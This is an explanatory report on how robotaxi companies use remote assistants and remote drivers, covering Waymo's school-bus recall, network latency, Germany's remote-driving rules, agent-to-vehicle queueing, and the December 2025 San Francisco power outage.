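The ADS had long included features to keep the car from obstructing priority vehicles, such as buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car yielding to a school bus could classify itself as blocking the bus and move out of the way while children were still getting on or off.

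Waymo dates the first known case to 22 September. Its engineers identified the fault in October while analysing a rise in the number of cars passing school buses, and it sent corrected software to all affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The formal recall followed in December and covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo linked 12 citations to the defect and reported no collisions.

Federal attention had begun with an earlier event in Atlanta. NHTSA (2025) described a car that stopped for a bus, then drove around its front, close to students getting off, and continued past the extended stop arm.

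The violations continued after the update. Austin's school district told CBS News that Waymo had received its 20th citation of the school year by 1 December (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). By late January, the district had documented 23 incidents and Atlanta's schools had recorded nine, according to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026). The January car received its wrong answer during this period. The NTSB later investigated another Austin case, from 25 March (*NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*, Talk1370, 2026).

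In November, the district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while school buses were loading and unloading, and said that Waymo refused. Lung and Carlson (2026), in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*, reported that Waymo and the district met in December to review data on the buses' light patterns.

Waymo says its cars handle school buses better than people do. Its safety chief, Mauricio Peña, told CBS News that they safely navigate thousands of school-bus encounters a week and that human drivers in Austin used to commit more than 10,000 violations a year (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*). Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, disagrees, citing a rough estimate that Waymo's record is perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers (*NTSB Investigates Waymo School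 Bus Incidents*). A fair comparison needs the number of times Waymo's cars and human drivers each met a loading bus in the same city, and neither Peña nor Koopman provides it.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall fixed the defect. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo finished installing the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026) reports that the agency also wants to identify what caused these later incidents.

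Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. The lack of citations is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holiday, and citations depend on someone recording the violation. Many districts' buses lack the cameras that Austin's buses carry for this purpose.

The recall remedy would probably not have helped on 12 January. It stops a car from moving off when the ADS has determined that a bus's signals are active, but the car that day moved off after an agent had told it the signals were inactive.

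### Can the software reject bad advice?

All the companies assured Markey that the ADS would not follow dangerous advice, but his office cited the Austin case as a reason for doubt. Waymo's most specific promise is that the ADS will refuse unsafe path suggestions, and it tests this with every software release. However, the agent in the Austin case did not suggest a path. Zoox claimed more broadly that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk".

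The car can fairly easily check a path that a remote agent suggests. If the agent draws a route through a parked van, the car's sensors can detect the van independently of what the agent believes. The agent's answer to a factual question is harder to check, because the car asked when its own evidence was unclear and so has little to compare the answer with.

Some invented numbers illustrate the problem. Suppose the ADS puts a 70% probability on the bus's signals being active, and assumes that agents answer correctly 95% of the time. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active becomes

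(0.70 × 0.05) / (0.70 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.95) ≈ 0.11, or 11%.

The answer has made the stop signal improbable, when before it was probable. If the ADS had started at 99.9%, the same "No" would have left it at about 98%, and the car could reasonably have stayed where it was. But at 99.9%, the ADS would have little reason to ask. Waymo has not published how its software weighs an agent's answer, so this calculation only illustrates the difficulty.

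Traffic has to stop for school buses because a child may appear too late for anyone to brake. A Waymo car passing a bus can still detect a child and brake, as the company pointed out in its recall report on the earlier defect, but it may not stop in time. In Santa Monica, the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. According to Waymo's account, which Blad quotes, the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph and still hit her.

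Austin isn't the only case in which a car acted on a false statement about a signal. *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* (Koopman, 2025) describes a case in San Francisco in which a remote assistant told a Waymo car that a red traffic light was green. The car entered the junction, which led to a mishap with a crossing vehicle that had right of way. Nobody was seriously injured. Two cases are too few to establish an error rate.

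### What might catch a wrong answer

A company could require a second agent to agree before a car that has stopped for a possible school bus moves off. In the invented example, a second, independent "No" would cut the probability of active signals from 11% to about 0.6%. Real agents would not be fully independent, because two people who see the same unclear picture may make the same mistake. The second agent should get a different camera view or a later image, and shouldn't see the first answer. None of the six letters describes such a rule.

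A conservative default would give the agent less power. The car would wait until its own sensors detected the stop arms folding or the bus pulling away, and a "No" from the agent alone could not release it. Even an 11% chance of passing a loading bus is too high when the alternative is a short wait. The rule would hold up traffic behind a car that had stopped for an empty, parked bus, so it would need a fallback, such as a call to a supervisor after a minute or two.

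Better questions would require fewer resources than either. The prompt could show a few seconds of video with the lights and stop arms marked, and include a separate question about each. It could offer "can't tell" as an answer, which the car would treat as a reason to wait. It could also state that the car has already stopped for the bus and will drive past if the answer is "No". This would give the agent and the car the common ground that Klein and his colleagues wanted between people and machines.

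None of these changes would help a car that never requests advice. They also take more of the agents' time, so a company has a reason to reserve them for questions where a wrong answer could hurt someone.

### Are remote assistants drivers?

Koopman thinks that for current systems, any remote assistance that involves vehicle motion should probably count as driving. He argues that if a person in the car had decided to enter the junction in San Francisco on a red light, everyone would call that person the driver and blame them for a crash. The remote assistant supplied the decisive input, so Koopman suggests that the assistant was driving too. He accepts that roles vary along a spectrum and that an assistant may carry only part of the responsibility for safety.

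The companies answer with SAE's definitions, which separate giving advice from driving. They also cite a 2023 best practice from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group within SAE's organisation. It states that the ADS alone determines how to carry out a suggestion safely. Aurora says it led the work on these definitions, so they are partly the industry's description of itself. The NTSB nevertheless uses SAE's term "remote assistance" for the Novi agent's work.

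The companies have a good point about control, because an assistant who cannot brake can't be expected to prevent a collision, and rules written for drivers would fit the job badly. Koopman's test is also rather broad, since someone who tells a lorry driver by radio that a flooded road is open may cause a crash without driving. Aurora similarly compares its specialists to the dispatchers who advise human truckers.

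But a trucker can look at the water and stop, whereas the car in Austin asked because it could not settle the question itself, and it then relied on the reply. SAE's scheme makes detecting and responding to objects and events part of the dynamic driving task, and recognising an active stop signal looks very much like detection. Koopman's argument is stronger here. The companies' distinction holds up well for a suggested path, which the ADS can test, but much less well for a yes or no that it has to accept without checking.

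Some remote assistance comes close to remote driving. A Waymo tool lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, to get it out of a lane on a fast road. Waymo does not count this as remote driving, and told Senator Markey that nobody had used the tool outside training.

Koopman does not want the label to shift the blame for crashes onto remote staff, whom he calls "semi-disposable" and who may not live where the crash happens. The agent in Novi gave a wrong answer, but Waymo chose the wording of the question, the view shown with it, and how far the car would rely on the reply.

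## Driving a vehicle from a distance

A remote driver usually works at a desk with a wheel, pedals and a row of screens. The vehicle depends on a steady stream of commands, so the driver can't take several seconds to respond, as a remote assistant can while the ADS keeps driving.

Shi and colleagues distinguish two uses of remote driving. In continuous remote driving, a person drives the whole trip and the vehicle has no active automated driving system (ADS). In event-based remote driving, a person drives a Level 4 vehicle past a situation it cannot handle, and the ADS then takes over again.

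### From the camera to the brakes

Suppose a child steps out in front of a remotely driven car. The car's cameras record her, and an on-board computer compresses the video to fit through a mobile connection. The network carries the video to the control centre, where another computer decompresses and displays it. The driver sees the child, decides to brake and presses the pedal. Sensors in the pedal turn that movement into a command, which the network carries back to the car, and the car brakes.

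Germany's regulation on remotely driven vehicles, *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2025), divides the delay in remote driving into two parts. Glass-to-glass latency is the time from when the camera captures an image until the driver's screen shows it in full. Command latency is the time from when the pedal or wheel sends its signal until the command reaches the parts that move the brakes or steering. Round-trip latency is the sum of the two.

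The car keeps moving during this delay and while the driver reacts:

distance travelled = speed × (round-trip latency + reaction time)

If a remote operator takes 1 second to react and the round-trip latency is 300 milliseconds, the car travels 5.8 metres at 10 mph and 17.4 metres at 30 mph before it starts to brake. Hard braking, at 7 metres per second squared, then adds about 1.4 metres at 10 mph and 13 metres at 30 mph. A driver inside the car with the same reaction time would travel 13.4 metres at 30 mph before braking, so the latency adds 4 metres, roughly the length of a small car.

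Delay also makes steering harder. A driver who turns the wheel sees no effect for 300 milliseconds, so they may turn it too far and then have to correct. Slowing down helps because the car drifts less between the mistake and the correction.

### How long the delays are

Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies for their average and worst-case latencies. Aurora and Tesla gave neither. The table shows the figures his office published for the other five.

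| Company | Typical one-way latency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms | Not reported |
| Waymo, centres abroad | 250 ms | Not reported |
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 ms | 500 ms |
| Zoox | Not reported | 333 ms |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not reported |
| Motional | 300 ms from vehicle to agent, 80 ms back | Not reported |

The office calls Waymo's figures averages, but Waymo's letter gives them as medians, so half of its transmissions take longer. The office does not say whether the worst-case times are one-way.

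One-way figures understate the delay a remote driver would experience, because video has to reach the driver and commands have to travel back. Motional's delays in the two directions add up to 380 milliseconds. If Waymo's latency is the same both ways, its round trip takes 300 milliseconds from the United States and 500 from abroad. None of these companies uses its link for remote driving, but the figures show the delay on ordinary connections.

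Markey's office argues that dangerous situations can arise in tenths of a second, so a remote agent with an outdated view may give wrong advice. It cites a 2019 paper by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues for the claim that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but doesn't state whether the delay is one-way or round-trip. It also acknowledges that no research or federal standard has identified how much delay makes remote assistance dangerous.

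The companies reply that advice is not time-critical. Zoox says its staff never have to respond in real time to prevent a collision, because the robotaxi controls its own path and can stop without them. Waymo avoids remote driving altogether because, it says, remote driving is more sensitive to latency than advice is.

The companies are right about a car that has stopped safely and needs a route around an obstacle. If an agent needs four seconds to choose a path, shortening the round trip by 0.2 seconds makes little difference. The car can also check the path against what its sensors detect when it arrives.

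Markey's concern is justified when the answer can go out of date and the car cannot check it. For example, a school bus might switch on its red lights just after an agent has decided that they were off. Even here, the agent's thinking time is usually a bigger problem than network delay. Attaching an expiry time to each answer would help more than faster connections. May Mobility's letter describes such a safeguard, which stops its vehicles from carrying out expired commands.

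The office and Waymo also disagree about how much distance affects latency. Waymo claims that physical distance matters much less than the route data takes through the network, and points out that its US centres are over 1,000 miles apart but have the same latency. The office replies that Waymo's own latency is two-thirds higher from abroad. Both have a point. Light takes about 56 milliseconds to travel through 11,200 kilometres of optical fibre, roughly the distance from San Francisco to Manila. That would account for about half of the extra 100 milliseconds, and no improvement to the network can remove it.

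### What the driver cannot see or feel

A person inside a car judges depth partly by comparing the views from their two eyes and by moving their head. An ordinary screen shows both eyes the same flat image. The remote driver can still judge depth from the size and movement of objects, but may find it harder to judge a narrow gap or the distance to a kerb. The German rules require the screen to mark the vehicle's outer dimensions if the driver cannot see them clearly. They also allow headsets that track head movement, but don't require them.

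Peripheral vision lets a driver notice a cyclist coming up alongside without looking for one. German rules require remote drivers of cars and light vans to have a forward view at least 210 degrees wide and 40 degrees high, plus the views that mirrors would provide. But more cameras produce more video to send, which may arrive later or with less detail over a weak mobile connection.

A driver inside a car can feel it brake, slide or hit a pothole. A remote driver in a fixed seat feels none of this, so the first sign of a skid may be the video turning in the wrong direction. Germany requires controls that help the remote driver sense brake pressure and steering resistance. Its compulsory training for remote drivers covers cybersickness, the nausea some people feel when they see movement but don't feel it.

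Sound is easier to restore. The control station must reproduce noises from around the vehicle so that the driver can tell where they come from, and the driver must not be able to switch them off. A driver needs to notice, for example, a siren approaching from behind. The maximum delay allowed for the picture also applies to the sound.

None of this equipment can show a remote driver what happened before they connected. Someone who has been driving remotely since the start of the trip may remember that a child on a scooter disappeared behind a van, but someone who joins halfway through sees only the van. Bainbridge's plant operators came in before their shifts to avoid this problem, but a remote driver called to a blocked junction doesn't have time to do that. Zhang and colleagues found that people already sitting in a vehicle took an average of 2.72 seconds to take over, and taking over a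 moving vehicle remotely probably takes longer. The one-second reaction time in the formula therefore suits only someone who is already driving.

Researchers have published little on which people are suited to remote driving, and technical requirements can't show how far a wide screen and good sound restore a remote driver's awareness. Germany therefore makes each vehicle's owner commission independent research into how remote driving affects traffic safety and the remote driver. Owners must submit an interim report every year and a final report 36 months after registration. No final report is due before December 2028.

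### Three ways of limiting the job

Companies deal with these weaknesses mainly by restricting speed and when a person may take control. The distances below assume a one-second reaction time and a round-trip latency of 300 milliseconds for Waymo and Tesla and 200 milliseconds, the normal German limit, for the last row.

| Design | What the person does | Top speed | Distance before the vehicle responds |
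|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's shoulder tool | Prompts a stopped car to creep forward at fixed steering angles | 2 mph | 1.2 m |
| Tesla's last resort | Takes direct control of a stranded car | 10 mph | 5.8 m |
| Remote driving under German rules | Drives with hand and foot controls | 80 km/h (50 mph) | 26.7 m |

Waymo's shoulder tool, still unused outside training as of February 2026, gives the person the least control. Tesla's letter to Markey describes steps that can end in direct control. Staff can first give advice, change the car's route, restart its systems or nudge it a short distance forwards or backwards. They may drive it themselves only when everything else has failed. Before they take control, the car's speed must be 2 mph or less and the ADS must grant them access. The car then limits them to 10 mph. Elsewhere, however, the letter states that the car must be stationary before direct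 control begins. The system also checks the connection and the car's condition before it accepts commands.

An operator who starts from a standstill, or close to it, has time to look around before moving the car. Tesla has the option so that a car in a bad position need not wait for a field crew or the emergency services. That is a real benefit, but such a car may well be surrounded by people and traffic, where 5.8 metres is a long way. The true distance could be longer or shorter, since Tesla did not disclose the latency.

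Vay, a Berlin company, normally moves its cars by remote driving. heise online's *Remote-controlled cars allowed to drive on public roads* explains that the German rules will let Vay deliver rental cars to customers' doors. Previously, according to Vay (2025), remote driving in Germany required an individual exemption permit. A Vay driver has the context that a Tesla operator lacks, but needs a good connection for the whole journey.

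In *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (2025), Hans, who works for Vay, and Walter argue that companies too often choose remote assistance because it is easier to build. They compare the two methods by reasoning through the tasks of a driverless truck, not by road tests. Their example of missing lane markings is persuasive. An assistant can help a truck past one confusing spot, usually after it has stopped, but can't do much if the markings are missing for several miles. A remote driver could take over before the truck reaches that stretch and keep it moving. Hans and Walter consider assistance sufficient at a toll or weigh station, where the truck is stationary and the difficulty is understanding the staff.

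They also acknowledge the main weakness of remote driving, which is that gaps in network coverage can split the area where it is possible into separate "ODD-Islands". An ADS could drive from one island to another, but only if it can handle the roads between them.

The companies' letters contain little information about crashes under remote control. Markey asked for every crash or near miss that remote staff had contributed to. Tesla, the only one of the seven that allows remote staff to drive, left that question out of its reply and cited trade secrets for the questions it did not answer. It said that it logs all remote actions and reviews them after crashes. Motional reported no such crashes or near misses, but its remote staff only give advice, so its record can't show how safe remote driving is.

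### When the link fails

If the connection fails, the remote driver cannot see the road or brake. Brettin and colleagues consider a perfectly reliable connection practically impossible. A company can use several mobile networks at once, but it does not control their masts or how many other people are using them. The vehicle must therefore be able to stop on its own.

The next table shows how far a vehicle would travel if it took half a second to detect the loss and then braked in a straight line. Hard braking is again 7 metres per second squared, and gentle braking is 3.

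| Speed when the link fails | Stopping distance, hard braking | Stopping distance, gentle braking |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 3.7 m | 5.6 m |
| 30 mph | 19.6 m | 36.7 m |
| 80 km/h | 46.4 m | 93.4 m |

At 10 mph, either stop is short enough that the operator will have seen most of the space before losing the picture. At 80 km/h, the vehicle has to respond to anything that enters the next 46 to 93 metres. It may also have to steer, since braking in a straight line on a bend will take it out of its lane.

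Hard braking shortens the stopping distance but surprises the driver behind. Brettin and some of his colleagues earlier simulated a remotely driven car that loses its link on an urban road and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle following. They varied how hard the car braked and how quickly the following driver reacted. A rear-end collision was highly likely even when the car braked no harder than a human driver would. They quote the British standard BSI Flex 1886, which describes stopping in a straight line as "unlikely to be a low-risk manoeuvre in many driving scenarios".

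In event-based remote driving, the ADS has already met something it cannot handle, so it may not be able to make a better stop. Brettin and colleagues therefore suggest a separate system used only to bring the vehicle to a suitable stop. This system would not need to be able to complete the trip, so engineers might be able to make it work in more places than the full ADS.

Other researchers have proposed keeping a corridor ahead of the vehicle free of obstacles, so that it always has room to brake. This would work well in a quiet depot, but on a busy street the vehicle would have to go slowly or leave large gaps that other drivers would fill. Neumeier and Christian Facchi have proposed planning routes around poor coverage and lowering the speed when the network performs badly. This makes a failure less likely but doesn't stop the vehicle when one happens.

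Under the stopping rule that Brettin and colleagues propose, remote driving could take a vehicle beyond the limits of its ADS, as is often claimed, but only as far as the separate system works. They allow for possible exceptions in emergencies, such as when a passenger is in immediate danger. One of them works for Vay, which has an interest in how regulators settle this question, although the proposed limit would also restrict Vay.

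### Germany's rules

The German rules took effect on 1 December 2025 and expire on 30 November 2030. They apply to vehicles that a person drives from outside, and do not change the separate law on autonomous vehicles. Each vehicle needs an operating licence from the federal motor transport authority, and the state authority must approve the area where it will drive. The rules cap remote driving at 80 km/h.

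Round-trip latency should not exceed 0.2 seconds. Above that, the control station must warn the driver and calculate a lower speed, at which the car would travel no further during the delay than it did in 0.2 seconds at its original speed:

adjusted speed = current speed × 0.2 / measured latency in seconds

At 80 km/h, a car travels 4.44 metres in 0.2 seconds. If latency rises from 0.2 to 0.25 seconds, the station calculates an adjusted speed of 64 km/h, at which the car covers the same distance in 0.25 seconds. If latency is still 0.25 seconds when the car reaches 64 km/h, the station repeats the calculation from that speed and gets about 51 km/h, then 41, so the car keeps slowing down while the problem lasts. The driver has to do the braking and must take the surrounding traffic into account.

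If a connection essential for remote driving breaks, the vehicle must detect this and reach a minimal risk condition by itself without endangering others. It must do the same if the driver leaves the seat or ignores a warning to pay attention. Both the driver and any passengers must have an emergency stop switch, and the vehicle must have automatic emergency braking that is separate from the system for reaching the minimal risk condition.

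The rules do not prescribe how the vehicle should carry out this stop, and they allow functions less capable than those the law requires for automated driving. Brettin and colleagues object that a Level 2 function is designed for human supervision, which is lost when the link breaks. The duty not to endanger others could rule out a crude stop in the lane, but only if the licensing authority demands evidence of how the vehicle would behave in traffic.

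Germany requires remote drivers to be at least 21, have held a licence for the same class of vehicle for three years, work directly for the vehicle's owner and pass a breath test before each shift. They and their control station must be in the country, and they may drive only one vehicle at a time. *Germany*, a commentary by the law firm Bird & Bird, notes that the employment rule prevents private car owners from hiring an outside company to drive for them.

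The law treats the person driving remotely as the vehicle's driver for as long as they control it or are required to. This makes responsibility clearer than it is for remote assistants, but it also gives remote drivers duties meant for someone inside the vehicle. Bird & Bird ask how someone in a control centre is supposed to set up a warning triangle after a breakdown, secure a load or wait at the scene of an accident.

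## How many vehicles one remote worker can support

German rules let a remote driver control only one vehicle at a time. A remote assistant can support many more because each vehicle drives itself between requests. Waymo's February 2026 figures show about 70 agents on duty for 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent.

This operator-to-vehicle ratio shows that the agents could not have been secretly driving the whole fleet, because 70 people can drive at most 70 cars at once. It is much weaker evidence of how busy the agents are.

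### What the ratio leaves out

At any moment, some cars in a fleet are parked, charging or in a workshop. Waymo's cars drove over four million miles a week, an average of about 23,800 miles every hour. Waymo doesn't give their speed, but assuming they averaged 15 mph in service, about 1,600 were driving at a typical moment, or 23 per agent. The ratio would be higher on a Friday evening and much lower before dawn.

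An agent's workload also depends on how often each car asks for help and how long an answer takes. Waymo does not disclose the request rate, but it told Markey in its letter that it tracks requests by city and time of day to plan staffing, and that better software has reduced the number of requests per mile. According to *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026), the fleet had grown to between 4,000 and 4,500 vehicles by October 2026. With the same 70 agents, that would be 57 to 64 vehicles each, but if requests per mile had fallen fast enough, the agents could still have less to do than in February.

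Waymo certifies agents for each type of request, so a car can be left waiting for a qualified agent while other agents are idle.

Comparisons between companies are even less reliable. The AV Market Strategist, an investment newsletter excerpted by Human Progress, claims that Chinese regulators long required about one remote safety operator for every three vehicles and have since loosened the rule. It also claims that the Chinese company Pony.ai had reached one operator per 20 vehicles by early 2025 and aimed for one per 30 by the end of that year. It concludes that Waymo is well ahead.

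That may be true, but the ratios can't prove it unless the operators do the same job. Someone who has to watch three cars continuously, which Shi and colleagues would call remote monitoring, is fully occupied even if none of them needs help. Waymo's agents only answer requests. The Chinese figures also come from an investment analyst's account, not the text of a regulation.

### A formula from robotics

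Robotics researchers use the term fan-out for the number of robots one person can operate, and estimate it like this:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long a person must spend on it before leaving it alone again. The estimated number of robots one person can support is neglect time divided by interaction time, plus one for the robot the person is currently dealing with.

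Suppose a robotaxi drives for 59 minutes and then needs one minute of an agent's time. The agent can help 59 other cars before the first one needs help again, so the fan-out is 60. A remotely driven car has a neglect time of zero, so its fan-out is one, which fits the German rule.

The formula works only if cars request help one at a time. But two cars may request help in the same minute, and then one has to wait.

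It also leaves out the time an agent needs to switch between cars. An agent who has just helped a car past a delivery van in Phoenix may next see a junction in San Francisco. They must then rebuild their situation awareness by working out where the car is, what help it needs and how traffic is moving. If this adds 15 seconds to each one-minute request, the fan-out drops from 60 to 48.

An agent can save those 15 seconds by answering before they have understood the scene, so a high fan-out may lead to more wrong answers. Waymo already assesses agents for cognitive overload and collects data on their speed and accuracy, so it could check whether they make more mistakes when requests come faster. None of the seven companies reported an experiment of this kind in its letter to Markey, so the public has no good evidence of how many vehicles an agent can support before accuracy falls.

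### How a queue forms

In a hypothetical example, a company has 2,000 vehicles on the road, and each sends an average of one request an hour. The 40 agents on duty each need 60 seconds to answer a request. About 33 requests arrive every minute and the agents can answer 40, so they are busy 83% of the time.

Requests arrive at random, so some still have to wait. Telephone engineers estimate this with the Erlang C formula:

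chance of waiting = X / (S + X)

Here, X = (aᶜ / c!) × c / (c − a), and S is the sum of aᵏ / k! for every k from 0 to c − 1. The number of agents is c, and a is the average number of agents the requests keep busy, which is 33.3 in this case. The chance of waiting comes to 19%, or about one request in five. The mean wait across all requests is

0.19 × 60 seconds / (40 − 33.3) ≈ 1.7 seconds.

The table shows what happens if the company cuts its staff and changes nothing else.

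| Agents | Vehicles per agent | Requests that wait | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50 | 19% | 1.7 seconds |
| 38 | 53 | 33% | 4.3 seconds |
| 36 | 56 | 55% | 12 seconds |
| 34 | 59 | 87% | 78 seconds |

Cutting the number of agents from 40 to 34 gives each agent only 18% more vehicles but makes the mean wait about 45 times longer. With 33 agents, the queue would keep growing. A planner who assumed a fan-out of 60 vehicles per agent would have concluded that 34 agents were enough.

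Certificates can have a similar effect. If the company divides its 40 agents into four groups of ten, each answering a quarter of the requests, nearly half the requests wait and the mean wait rises to about 18 seconds. The total work is the same, but agents in one group can't help when another is overloaded.

Erlang C assumes that cars request help independently of one another, but a power failure gives many cars the same problem at once. Suppose it triples the requests to 100 a minute while the agents still answer 40. The queue then grows by 60 requests a minute and reaches 1,800 after 30 minutes.

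That figure is too high if every waiting car stops, because a stopped car sends no new requests. About 930 of the 2,000 cars would then be stopped after 30 minutes, and the number would level off at 1,200. Even if each moving car went back to one request an hour at the 30-minute mark, the agents would need more than an hour to clear the queue.

### The San Francisco power outage

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes sent a remote agent a request to confirm that it was safe to proceed and waited for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks out of caution during its early deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages.

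The fullest account of what followed is Waymo's January filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. Waymo (2026) reported that it detected some dark traffic signals as early as noon but that its cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 3 p.m. it began returning cars to the depot because its own facilities had lost power. Confirmation requests rose well above normal at about 5 p.m., agents took longer to reply, and some cars waited at dark junctions for a response. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m.

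A Waymo manager later told city supervisors that the company had not cancelled trips immediately because its protocol was to get passengers safely to their destinations. The power company had also been too optimistic in estimating when the lights would come back, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help, or nearly two per car. Some later accounts reported the number of stops as the number of vehicles. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) refers to "more than 1,500 confused robotaxis", and *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, a summary from the county transportation authority (SFCTA), makes the same mistake. Waymo had only about 1,000 robotaxis in the whole city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the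 robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

Not all of the 1,593 stops show a failure of remote assistance. Waymo noted that the count includes cars stuck in ordinary congestion, and that only a review of each stop could confirm whether the car needed help. In more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo also counted over 7,000 successful crossings of dark signals, but that figure doesn't show how many came after a long wait.

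Waymo told KQED that its roadside crews or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and that emergency workers moved two. City records show at least four incidents in which emergency workers moved cars, according to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). The agency believes even that is a large undercount because staff were too busy to write everything down.

The city identified 42 separate incidents involving autonomous vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of the reports mentioned more than one vehicle. Waymo cars blocked city transit vehicles in seven of the incidents, once for 41 minutes, and another Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes.

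City dispatchers also faced long waits on Waymo's telephone line for emergency services. They made 31 calls totalling 2 hours and 36 minutes, and spent most of that time on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Waymo told the supervisors that the surge in requests from cars had also delayed answers on this line, which suggests that the two services shared staff or systems. Dispatchers had already had trouble with the line during another emergency on 8 June 2025, when they made five calls without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with that problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

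The outage also disrupted mobile networks, so some cars may have lost contact with their agents. In its filing, Waymo doesn't mention this and blames the volume of requests. The timing supports that explanation, since the cars coped for hours before requests surged, but outsiders can't check it without the request data. At the hearing on 2 March 2026, Waymo declined to tell supervisors the ratio of remote operators to vehicles or how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that the company had at first refused to disclose even the number of stops.

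Koopman, writing in Fortune (2025), called the event an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. Management failed in that Waymo kept a rule from its early days after the fleet had outgrown it, and took almost an hour to suspend the service. But the rule was part of how the cars drove, and Waymo's remedy included changing the cars' software.

### Preventing the next backlog

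Waymo has improved its staffing for major incidents, but at the March hearing it could not say how many people it had added. Keeping enough staff in reserve for a surge this large is expensive. In the invented example, the company would need around 110 agents to handle the tripled requests at the standard 40 agents maintain under normal load, and about 70 of them would have little to do on most days. On-call agents would cost less, but if they took 15 minutes to log in, about 630 cars would already have stopped.

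Large companies can share agents between cities, and Waymo can reassign work from one of its centres to another. San Francisco supervisor Bilal Mahmood objected to relying on people in the Philippines during a local emergency. But for a confirmation check, the number of available agents matters more than where they are, and agents in another region are unlikely to lose power when San Francisco does. Sharing agents does mean that a surge in requests from San Francisco can delay answers to cars elsewhere.

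Priority rules can let agents help a car that is blocking an ambulance before one parked at the kerb, but they don't give the agents any more time. Waymo told supervisors it had created a triage system for operational problems. Such a system needs information on which cars are causing the most trouble, and a car at a dark junction may not detect that an ambulance is stuck three vehicles behind it.

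The order can also matter because agents may need to free particular cars before others can move. Stanford CIS pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others. An agent who handles each request separately might tell a car to proceed when the car in front of it is waiting for a different agent.

Waymo's main remedy is to reduce the number of requests the cars send. It can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context, so they send fewer requests about dark signals. This works at any fleet size, and in the invented example, cutting the tripled requests by two-thirds would restore the normal load. The risk is that an agent no longer has a chance to stop a car that is wrong about who has right of way at a dark junction, and one incorrectly marked region could affect hundreds of cars. Waymo's thousands of successful crossings suggest that many of the agents' checks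 were unnecessary, but it hasn't published how often agents answered that a car should not proceed, which would show how much safety the checks provided.

A company can also withdraw vehicles before the queue grows too long. Zoox told Markey in a letter that, as normal practice, it monitors how busy its remote staff are in real time and can reduce the number of robotaxis available, call in more staff or transfer work to another centre. Waymo has added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about failed signals.

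In the invented example, about 265 cars would have stopped after five minutes and about 1,120 after 55 minutes, which is roughly how long after its surge Waymo suspended service. Acting early matters because, even after a company suspends service, its cars still have to finish their trips and cross dark junctions to get back to the depot or find somewhere to park. In San Francisco, reports to the city peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had stopped offering rides.

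Withdrawing vehicles early and reducing needless requests is the most promising combination because both reduce the load before it reaches the agents. But withdrawal leaves people without rides during an emergency, and it will sometimes prove unnecessary. Companies also lose fares when they suspend service, which gives them a reason to delay.

A regulatory limit on waiting time would be more useful than a minimum number of agents per vehicle, because the same ratio of 50 vehicles per agent can mean a two-second wait on an ordinary day and blocked streets during a power failure. California has set a time limit for the emergency telephone line. A state law gave companies until 1 July 2026 to ensure that emergency workers could reach a person within 30 seconds. That limit doesn't cover requests from the cars themselves.

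Koopman and Missy Cummings, an engineer who studies autonomous systems, want companies to meet extra permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size (Roy, 2025, *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*). San Francisco's agencies similarly asked the state to require emergency plans that match the size of each fleet and are tested in exercises with the city. Waymo told the commission that the outage had raised no safety or reliability issues that the commission's new rules needed to address. The agencies have the better argument, because Waymo's checks had worked in smaller outages but failed when more cars needed them at once, and an exercise could have revealed that limit beforehand.

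## When the vehicle stops and waits for a human

When a driverless vehicle cannot continue its trip, it has to stop, and then someone has to get it moving again. J3016 requires only that the vehicle be stable and stopped. It does not specify where the vehicle should stop or for how long, though both matter a great deal to other road users.

### Choosing where to stop

A vehicle in trouble can stop in its lane, pull over, or keep driving to a better place, such as a car park or depot. Its options depend on what has gone wrong. A car with failed sensors can't safely look for a parking space, whereas one that has only lost its mobile connection may still be able to drive normally.

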